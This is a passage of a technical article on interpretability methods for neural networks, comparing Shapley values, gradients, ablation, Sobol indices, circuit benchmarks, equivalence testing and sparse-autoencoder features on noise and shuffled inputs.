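So far, we have replaced each absent mention with the phrase "the city". We could instead average over what the note might have contained. If each absent mention names Paris half the time, independently of the other, A's mentions get 0.125 each and B's get −0.25 each. B's mentions got zero before because the baseline was neutral. Averaging reveals B's dependence without an interaction term.

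Averaging raises the problem of how to choose the replacement values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two options:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{R})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $R$ contains the parts outside $S$. The *interventional* version holds the parts in $S$ at their actual values and draws the parts in $R$ without regard to them. The *observational* version draws the parts in $R$ only from inputs that share those values, so the combinations stay plausible. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the parts are independent of each other.

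Suppose a feature reads the first mention and ignores the second, $f = x_1$, in a collection where half the notes name Paris and the two mentions always match. For a note that names Paris, the interventional definition gives the first mention 0.5 and the second 0. Under the observational definition, knowing either mention reveals the other, so $v_{\text{obs}}$ rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as either is known. Each mention therefore gets 0.25, even though the feature never reads the second.

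Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was 0. Its observational Shapley value was not 0, because body mass index correlates with inputs the model uses.

Giving credit to inputs the model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because observational scores also gave credit to causal genes the model didn't use. Interventional scores did better with a model of loan defaults. Resetting an applicant's highest-scoring inputs to their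 average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the inputs were ranked by interventional scores.

Someone testing whether a particular feature responds to a particular word needs the interventional definition, for the same reason the loan applicant does. The drawback is that the model has to process implausible inputs, such as a note about a traveller who lands in Lyon and has two nights booked in Paris. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a compromise for when the causal relations between the inputs are known. Setting one input can then change the inputs it causes, but an input gets no credit for another input's effect merely because the two share a cause.

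### Inputs that settle the output and score zero

Even exact Shapley values can rank inputs in a misleading order. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports cases found by searching through small true/false functions. The paper takes an approach based on formal logic and calls an input *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. In some of the examples a relevant input scored 0, and in others an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one. A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three.

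Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The actual input is (1,1), and absent inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. As long as $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The scores are therefore

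$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

At (1,1), the input that determines the output has a Shapley value of 0, while the input that makes no difference gets all the credit. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed continuous functions with the same flaw, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

The zero for $x_1$ is a worse error than the 0.25 for $x_2$. The function uses $x_2$ whenever $x_1 = 0$, so 0.25 is defensible as a measure of whether $x_2$ matters somewhere, though poor as a measure of whether it matters at (1,1). The zero for $x_1$ is wrong in both senses, and it comes from the same cancellation as in feature B. Changing only $x_1$ to 0 would reveal the dependence, because the output moves from 1 to 1.5.

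Defenders of SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating these scores, have pointed to its record in published science and to the more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour, but they have narrowed their own criticism. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they blame the choice of $v$, not Shapley's formula. They now favour setting $v(S) = 1$ if fixing the parts in $S$ guarantees the output and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. In the example above, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

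For Marta's note, the repaired score gives each mention 0.5 for both feature A and feature B. Either mention alone guarantees that A is active, while both are needed to guarantee that B is inactive. The score's definition excludes constant functions, but extending it to C gives 0, because C's value is guaranteed with none of the input fixed. Unlike the original score, the repaired score separates both dependent features from the constant one. However, it no longer separates A from B, and it does not measure how far an activation moves.

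Checking a guarantee for a large network is usually impossible, so nuSHAP, the software by Létoffé and colleagues, checks it only against a sample of the model's behaviour. They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few inputs. They report essentially no correlation, which fits the mean overlap of 0.0 on images of handwritten digits but not the 0.84 on the small iris flower data set. Guarantees would be rare for a language model, because some rewording of the rest of the text can nearly always change an activation.

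### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that satisfy two conditions many researchers consider desirable. The first is completeness, also called efficiency. The second is linearity, which means that whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

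Even with only one input, completeness can make the score misrepresent how a function behaves near that input. If the actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0, the score has to be $f(1) - f(0)$. So $\min(1, 2x)$ scores 1 although it is flat around $x = 1$, and $4x(1-x)$ scores 0 although its slope at $x = 1$ is −4. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the actual input and any score, some model with many inputs has both.

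They state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose someone uses the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input, for instance whether its output is constant or changing. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting one behaviour, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

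and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The proof requires continuous inputs, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the result extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but it doesn't apply to a yes/no input such as "this mention says Paris", because such an input has no neighbourhood.

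The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests, because methods that satisfy both conditions exist. It limits what can be inferred from their scores about the model's behaviour near the input. It does not rule out using gradients to predict the effect of very small changes, or using any of these scores on linear models. It also does not apply to running the model repeatedly with different values of the input in question, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

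Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the theorem's worst case arises in practice, training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

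### Variation over many inputs

All the scores so far describe a single note. To find out whether a feature ever depends on some part of its input, researchers can measure variation over a whole collection. Sobol indices, which come from the study of complex simulations, split a function's variance among its inputs. For part $i$, with $x_{-i}$ standing for all the other parts, the two standard indices are

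$$\text{First-order}_i = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{Total}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-i})\big].$$

The first-order index measures how well the part of the input under study, $x_i$, alone predicts the feature. The total index, $\mathbb{E}_{x_R}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_R)]$, is the feature's average variance when the rest of the input, $x_R$, is fixed.

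A *Shapley effect* applies Shapley's formula to explained variance, with $v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_S])$. Learning the value of another part never reduces the explained variance, so no contribution is negative and the cancellation that hid feature B cannot happen. Owen proved in 2014 that for independent inputs the Shapley effect lies between the two Sobol indices. If each mention names Paris half the time, independently of the other, each mention gets these values:

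| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 3/32 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Total index | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first-order index misses B, because knowing one mention doesn't help predict B. The total index and the Shapley effect both separate A and B from C. When the parts vary independently, a total index of 0 for a part means that the feature essentially never responds to that part anywhere in the collection, so the total index is the most direct test of whether the feature ever depends on a part. Shapley effects are more useful for dividing the variance among parts, but they don't measure interactions separately. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* adds an extended index that does.

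The parts of ordinary text are rarely independent. For the feature $f = x_1$ and notes whose two mentions always match, the total index is 0 for both mentions, because fixing one also fixes the other, so it misses the mention that the feature uses. The Shapley effect gives each mention half of the variance, including the one that the feature doesn't use. Owen and Prieur show that when a function uses only one of two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$, the other input gets $\rho^2/2$ of the variance, or 32% at a correlation of 0.8. They consider such sharing reasonable, since either of two perfectly correlated inputs would predict the output equally well, but it does not show which one the function uses.

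An experimenter can avoid this by writing notes in which each part varies independently, though some combinations will be odd. The collection also has to include inputs on which the feature activates. If a feature is active on one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts will contain no active cases about 90% of the time. All the feature's estimated indices will then be 0, like those of C.

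## Which measure should be trusted when they disagree?

The measures conflict on the three toy features, even though every calculation is exact. This table gives the changes from replacing or restoring mentions as absolute values.

| Measurement on Marta's note | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one mention with "the city" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace both mentions, with "the city" or "Rome" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
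| Gradient times change, per mention | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, per mention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, per mention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one mention in the neutral or Rome note | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction between the mentions | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total index over many notes, per mention | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

Every row correctly gives C a zero. A and B do depend on the note, but all except the last three rows wrongly give a zero to at least one of them. Two of those last three would fail on other features. A feature that needs both mentions stays at 0 when only one is restored, and a feature that adds up the mentions has no interaction. The total index detects the dependence in all of these cases, but only if the parts vary independently.

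The four families also differ in cost and in the link they test. Here $d$ is the number of parts.

| | Ablation | Gradients | Counterfactual swaps | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they estimate | Change when a stand-in replaces a part or feature | Slope at the actual input, or slopes added up along a path | Change between two meaningful inputs | Average contribution over all orders |
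| Link tested | Either, in separate experiments | Either, or the route through a feature | Input to feature; both links with activation patching | Either, depending on what counts as a part |
| Model runs | One per part, or $2^d$ for every combination | One forward and one backward pass for all parts; 5 to 300 times that for integrated gradients | One per swapped input, plus one per patched feature | $2^d$ exactly, or $d+1$ per sampled order |
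| Typical false "independent" | Another copy remains, or later layers compensate | The feature is saturated or inactive | Both inputs share the property, or a backup takes over | Positive and negative contributions cancel |
| Typical false "dependent" | The model reacts to the damage or the stand-in | Gradient times activation credits a constant feature | The swap changes more than the fact, or the patch creates a new pathway | Correlated inputs share the credit |

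A claim such as "this feature responds to the second mention of Paris" is about what happens when that mention changes, so an experiment that changes it is better evidence than a gradient or an average. This doesn't make the experiment's score the correct one. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting scores is correct, because the methods start from different assumptions, and that is true of the scores themselves. It is harder to decide which changes the experiment should make, and how many at once.

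### When methods agree with one another

Comparing methods with direct interventions, as well as with one another, can test whether their agreement is a reason to trust them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for three methods in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They ran GPT-2 Small on one-sentence film reviews and recorded 32,768 SAE features in layer 7 at the last token of each review. They then trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive. The linear classifier was 76% accurate, and the one with a hidden layer was 74% accurate.

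SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input scored the features by their influence on the classifier. To get a reference for comparison, Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on features inside GPT-2, either setting a feature to zero or adding a fixed amount to its activation (steering). They then measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The main comparison is therefore about how features affect the output.

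For the linear classifier, the three methods are mathematically identical, so their agreement is uninformative. For the other classifier, they ranked 116 features similarly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between pairs of methods. They agreed much less with the steering results, where the correlation with the size of a feature's effect was 0.28 for SHAP and for integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input. Only the two correlations of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No method predicted the direction of the effect, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03.

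These results are less surprising given that the scores describe the classifier, while the reference measures GPT-2. A feature can help the classifier recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose the next word, so a score that is accurate for the classifier can still be wrong for GPT-2.

The averaging also makes the direction of a feature's effect hard to predict. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. The classifier's raw weights, which do not include this difference, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effect. All three methods use the same background reviews, which probably also makes them agree with one another whether or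 not a feature matters in GPT-2.

Scores for individual reviews seemed to predict the size of effects much better than average scores did. However, many features with high average scores were inactive in any given review, and silencing an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features, average scores predicted size better for the classifier with a hidden layer, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08 for individual scores. Individual scores still predicted direction better (0.09 against −0.44), but 0.09 is close to no relationship.

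Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. They either deleted the only sentiment word or appended a clause such as "it was wonderful", and checked whether each method ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. SHAP had an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but 0.520, close to guessing, for deletions, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

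Their explanation is that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out. The sentiment word's position may also contribute. An appended clause puts that word right beside the last token, where they read the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

These results come from one small model, but that is enough to refute the idea that agreement between methods guarantees agreement with interventions. They do not show how often methods agree with each other but disagree with interventions. The correlation of 0.28 was measured on one layer of that model, with one SAE and one task, and it might be higher if the scores explained GPT-2's own output. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a similar warning from circuit research, that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how well either reproduces the model's behaviour.

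### Benchmarks for locating components

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that judges methods by intervention. Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The benchmark then keeps the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, gives everything else its activations from a counterfactual prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains:

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

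Here $m$ is a logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer equals the full model's. One score, CMD, is the average distance from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, for which the score is an AUC.

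| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2, names (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names (CMD) | Llama-3.1, hard science questions (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
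| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |

Exact patching was best on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. It is so slow that it was run on a smaller sample of prompts, which Mueller and colleagues suggest may have hurt its score. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of each connection separately, and these effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

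*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name. Under ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14, because the backups took over when the primary heads failed. Holding later components at their original values as well gave the primary heads a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

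However, holding later components fixed does not always help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built it into a search that patches sets of attention heads together, and fixing all the eligible later heads made the resulting circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Across 15 combinations of model and task, their search with one standard setting per model did slightly better than exact patching of single heads (0.65 against 0.64), measured by how much damage removing the circuit did. On the largest model, the search took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97, but the search was slower on the two smaller models.

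Combining methods can help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging three gradient-based scores with a learned mask raised CPR, the benchmark's other score, from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2's name task. CPR is the average of $f$ over circuit sizes, so higher is better. Another entry dropped connections whose scores changed sign when its developers resampled the data. It had some of the best CMD scores, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

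The choice of score can also change the winner. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a mask called MAttr at many circuit sizes at once. It led the benchmark with a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits give the right answer a far larger advantage than the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's circuits with their own on 12 combinations of model and task. On a score that penalises overshooting, their circuits totalled 9.1 and MAttr's totalled 1.0.

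A component can also be important for a task without being specific to it. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that integrated gradients found damaged the target task about as much as removing the heads that the best methods found. But on three tasks, removing the integrated gradients heads damaged other tasks more, on average, than the target. For the "mentions Paris" feature, the equivalent check is whether silencing it harms only answers about Paris or the model's answers in general.

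These benchmarks mostly reward finding sets of components that reproduce or disrupt a behaviour. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model. Known circuits come from artificial models. Researchers make these by compiling a simple program into a network, then training a more realistic network to perform the same computation.

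### Why "no effect found" is not independence

If swapping "Paris" for "Rome" produces no significant change in a feature, the feature may still depend on the city. The test might have had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 20 features, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or higher. With 116 features, the correlation must be about 0.26 or higher, so Xie and Al-Moubayed could easily have missed weaker relationships, as they acknowledge.

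To argue for independence, the experimenter needs to decide in advance how small a change counts as negligible. Call this margin $m$. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out changes larger than $m$ in either direction. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the average change $\hat\Delta$ has to lie inside the margin:

$$-m < \hat\Delta - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < m,$$

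where SE is the standard error.

Suppose the same swap changes a feature known to track Paris by 2.0, and the experimenter sets $m$ at 0.2, a tenth of that. The feature under test changes by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between notes. With 25 notes, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.31, so the result is inconclusive. With 100 notes, it runs from −0.08 to 0.18, which supports the claim that the average change is negligible. The result of an ordinary significance test would have been "no effect" in both cases.

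An average can still hide changes in opposite directions. With a standard deviation of 0.8, most individual notes changed by more than the margin. This may mean that the feature responds to the city in different ways in different notes, or only that its value shifts a little whenever any word changes. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a reference distribution from irrelevant edits, such as replacing "Friday" with "Monday". If $k$ of $B$ irrelevant edits change the feature at least as much as the Paris swap does, then

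$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same logic with randomised copies of the network, and notes that the number of copies limits how small $p$ can be. With 20 copies the minimum is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The irrelevant edits have to go through the same selection as the real one. If a researcher reports whichever of 32,768 features changed most, they should compare that change with the largest change among all 32,768 after each irrelevant edit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this principle by repeating its entire selection procedure under the assumption of no effect.

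Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, combined a margin with a reference distribution to study image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block of the network with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they made a change of the same size but shuffled its numbers, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Before the main runs, they set a margin of 0.10 percentage points. In the smallest MambaVision model, the difference in accuracy loss between the real and shuffled changes, averaged over blocks, was between −0.044 and +0.016 points, within that margin. The same test found differences of up to 4.2 points in another classifier, DeiT-Small, so it could detect an effect.

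Kousar and Zia also point out a weakness in their margin. Removing one block of that model did only 0.34 points of damage on average, so a margin of 0.10 was almost a third of the effect. When they removed all blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects, far more than shuffled changes caused. Their equivalence result holds for the average effect of removing single blocks, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the blocks' content does not matter.

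A null result also applies only to the output that the experimenter measured. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations inside eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their yes-or-no answers separated real from sham alterations at about chance level (AUC 0.5007), and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. A model trained to report such changes scored close to 1.0 in the same procedure, so the test was sensitive enough. Yet one of the models always gave the same answer, while its stated confidence separated real from sham alterations with an AUC of 0.647.

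*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that patching and ablating a model's weights measure different quantities, and that redundancy can make the two disagree. If so, an ablation that shows no effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, even if more data makes the measurement more precise.

### A protocol

These steps apply the methods to the claim that a "mentions Paris" feature depends on Marta's note and influences the answer.

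1. Name the part of the input, the feature, the token position at which to read it and the output score. Here the part is the two mentions of Paris. Fix the margin for a negligible change before looking at the results.
2. Choose controls. Include a feature known to respond to "Paris", one known to be nearly constant, such as a massive activation, and a set of irrelevant edits. If the feature known to respond does not change, the test is too weak to support any conclusion.
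3. If there are many candidate features, screen them with gradients. Attribution patching, with corrections where the reliability score flags a problem, is the affordable choice for large models. Zhang and Wang put the cost of integrated gradients for models with 8 billion or more parameters at about 25 GPU-days per task. Also test a random sample of low-scoring features by intervention, because saturated features can have a gradient of zero. If 3 of 100 respond, the screen is missing about 3% of the features it rejects.
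4. Remove each mention alone and then both together, using at least two stand-ins.
5. Replace "Paris" with "Rome" in one place and then in both, and restore "Paris" in the Rome note. Record the direction of each change as well as its size.
6. Test the link from feature to output separately. Patch the feature's value from the Rome run into the Paris run and the reverse, then patch it together with likely backups. Repeat with later components held at their original values.
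7. Where nothing changes, run an equivalence test and compare the result with the irrelevant edits.
8. Report every result, including the conflicting ones, along with the stand-ins, prompts, baseline, output score and number of runs.

Conflicting results are worth reporting separately because the pattern often suggests the cause, which an average would hide.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
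|---|---|---|
| Removing either mention does nothing, but removing both lowers the feature | Each mention is enough | Restore one mention at a time |
| The gradient is zero, but a swap changes the feature | The feature is saturated or inactive | Measure it at points between the two inputs |
| Removal changes the feature as much as an irrelevant deletion does | The feature responds to damaged text | Swap in a fluent alternative of the same length |
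| A swap changes the feature, but patching the feature does not change the output | The output does not use the feature, or a backup compensates | Patch likely backups together, and hold later components fixed |
| Setting the feature to zero changes the output, but no swap changes the feature | The network needs the feature as a constant | Replace it with its average value |

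## Do models activate meaningful features when the input is noise?

Suresh and colleagues argue that as an input loses its structure, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models and many image models) increasingly activates "coherent yet input-insensitive semantic features", and that these features lead to hallucinated output. Their experiments with noise images and shuffled inputs examine how the input affects the features, and their experiments with summaries mainly examine how the features affect the output.

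### Features learned from noise

The noise experiment used CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions. Suresh and colleagues generated 1.3 million images in which every colour value was an independent random number. Using only these images, they trained a separate SAE on the activations of each of CLIP's 12 layers. To find out what each feature might represent, they then ran 50,000 labelled photographs through the model and picked the 16 that activated the feature most. They called the feature interpretable if the labels of those 16 photographs were similar in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

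Many features passed this test. Those in layer 3 mostly responded to simple properties, such as a position in the picture or a repetitive texture. Layer 6 had features for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and layer 12 had features for elephants, cat faces and jack-o'-lanterns. A smaller number, mainly in the early and middle layers, could also steer the model. To test this, Suresh and colleagues added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations for 32 photographs on which the feature was inactive. The feature passed only if CLIP's label changed to the feature's own label for all 32.

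Both tests measure what the features do on photographs. A feature gets the label "elephants" because elephants activate it more than almost anything else in the collection, so on photographs its value depends heavily on the input. Toy feature C, which is constant, would have no top 16 photographs. The steering test shows that the feature can affect CLIP's label when an experimenter raises it. Neither test shows how strongly the elephant feature activates on noise, or whether it activates on all noise images or only some. To support the claim of input-insensitivity, the feature's value would have to stay about the same from one noise image to the next, and ideally between noise and photographs too. Suresh and colleagues give the feature's activation on its top photographs, about 2.4, but no figure for noise.

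The photographs are also unfamiliar inputs for an SAE trained only on noise. Its features may group them by theme because many directions in CLIP's activation space do, including ones with no special role when the input is noise. Comparing the features with random directions would test this, but Suresh and colleagues report no such comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues ran similar comparisons in language models. They fixed random values for the part of the SAE that decides when a feature activates, and about 30% of the features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. They also tested whether features could be used to edit one fact and leave others alone, for example making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points did this as well as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72). With directions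 fixed completely at random, the score fell to 0.57–0.62. Successful editing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an SAE has found a meaningful direction.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and they tested whether the explanation predicted which words activated the feature. In the largest model, the explanations' scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A coherent explanation can therefore reflect patterns in the data that persist even in an untrained network.

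This doesn't account for all the noise features. Features in the random models usually responded to one or a few specific tokens, and they did not become more complex in later layers as the trained model's features did. A feature that responds to elephants across poses and backgrounds looks more like something CLIP learned. Steering also suggests this, because an untrained CLIP has no useful labels to steer towards.

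Heap and colleagues also gave the trained Pythia model noise by replacing the numbers that encode each token with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. The explanations of the resulting features did little better than chance. This is compatible with the CLIP result, because these explanations came from words that the model had never received and so had nothing to predict, whereas Suresh and colleagues trained on noise but took their labels from real photographs. Neither result shows what a feature's activation on noise means.

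### The same noise, two dictionaries

Suresh and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with SAEs that started from different random weights. They measured overlap as the number of features found by both SAEs divided by the number found by at least one. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the later layers. If the two SAEs are the same size, about 52%, 25% and 40% of each SAE's features also appear in the other.

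They interpret the dip as "conceptual wandering", in which the model's middle layers explore many possible concepts before settling on a few. But CLIP's weights were the same in both cases, and the noise came from the same distribution. The difference was in the SAEs' training, so the dip shows that noise activations in the middle layers can be broken down in many different ways. This might reflect a property of those layers, such as a lack of clear structure on noise, but it isn't evidence that CLIP itself activated different concepts. Claims based on a single noise feature are also unreliable, since a second SAE may not contain that feature.

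### Counting features in shuffled inputs

For the shuffling experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on natural images for CLIP and on ordinary text for Pythia-160M. They then cut images into square pieces and text into groups of 1 to 30 consecutive words, shuffled the pieces, and counted the active features. The table gives the average counts for some of the layers.

| Input and layer | Intact | Largest pieces shuffled | Smallest pieces shuffled | Change from intact to smallest |
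|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, layer 6 | 966.4 | 974.2 | 1,004.3 | +4% |
| Images, layer 7 | 1,006.6 | 1,005.9 | 1,006.9 | 0% |
| Text, layer 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 | −1% |
| Text, layer 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 149.0 | +121% |
| Text, layer 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 14.9 | +35% |

The largest increases were 38 features for images and 81 for text. The text result is much stronger because the count more than doubled. The image result is small, and the SAEs used to measure it are hardly sparse. If the counts are per position, as is usual, the SAE for layer 6 uses about 966 features to describe 768 numbers. The penalty that keeps features inactive also varied between layers, from 0.1–0.4 in the first three to 0.00000001 in layer 6, so differences between layers may partly come from the SAEs. Some of the additional image features may also respond to the sharp edges where shuffled pieces of a photograph meet.

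Shuffled text is still input, with the same words in a different order. If 81 more features are active on average after shuffling, then an average of at least 81 features were inactive on the intact text and became active on the shuffled version. By the definition used throughout, those features depend on the input. They could still be insensitive to something narrower, such as the topic, so that a shuffled recipe and a shuffled court ruling might activate the same additional features. This can't be tested from the average count, which rises by 81 whether every text activates the same 81 new features or a different 81. Testing it would require comparing which features are active across texts, with an equivalence test for those that seem not to change.

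Another explanation is that the SAE uses more features than necessary to describe unfamiliar activations. Imagine a layer with two numbers per position and an SAE with two features, one for each of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On ordinary text, the activations always lie along one direction or the other, so one feature is enough. Suppose shuffled text produces (0.7, 0.7), which the network uses to represent a single property, "the word order is broken". The SAE has no feature for this property, so it activates both of its features, and the count doubles even though the network represents only one concept. Such a property is plausible, since Garg and Beck found that a simple classifier could tell damaged prompts from clean ones in the earliest layers.

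*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* provides further evidence that SAE features can be unreliable on unfamiliar text. It tested Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question can be answered and found that they transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question.

Features can also fail to activate on text that closely resembles the examples that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts in the style of those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the feature's real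 examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. An SAE can therefore miss a concept in one text and detect it in a similar one, so a feature that appears after shuffling may not represent anything new in the network.

Tian and colleagues measure "sensitivity", the chance that a feature activates on texts like its examples. This is different from input dependence, since toy feature C would have a perfect score even though it is active on everything.

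### Unfamiliar text that still has meaning

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) followed up in *At the Edge of Understanding* with milder changes than shuffling. They trained a small language model entirely on simple, correctly spelled children's stories, then added typos to its input. A typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features in layer 6. The increase was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, which has probably seen many typos in training. On exam questions designed to avoid overlap with training data, typos in 75% of the words activated up to 10.2% more features, and accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

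The paper calls these additional features "prompt insensitive", but again it only counts them. They became active when the spelling changed, so they are sensitive to at least that part of the prompt. Typos could also increase the count and lower accuracy without the additional features causing the errors.

To measure how unfamiliar an input is, the 2026 paper combines the SAE's reconstruction error with the activations of rare features in an "energy score":

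$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i a_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

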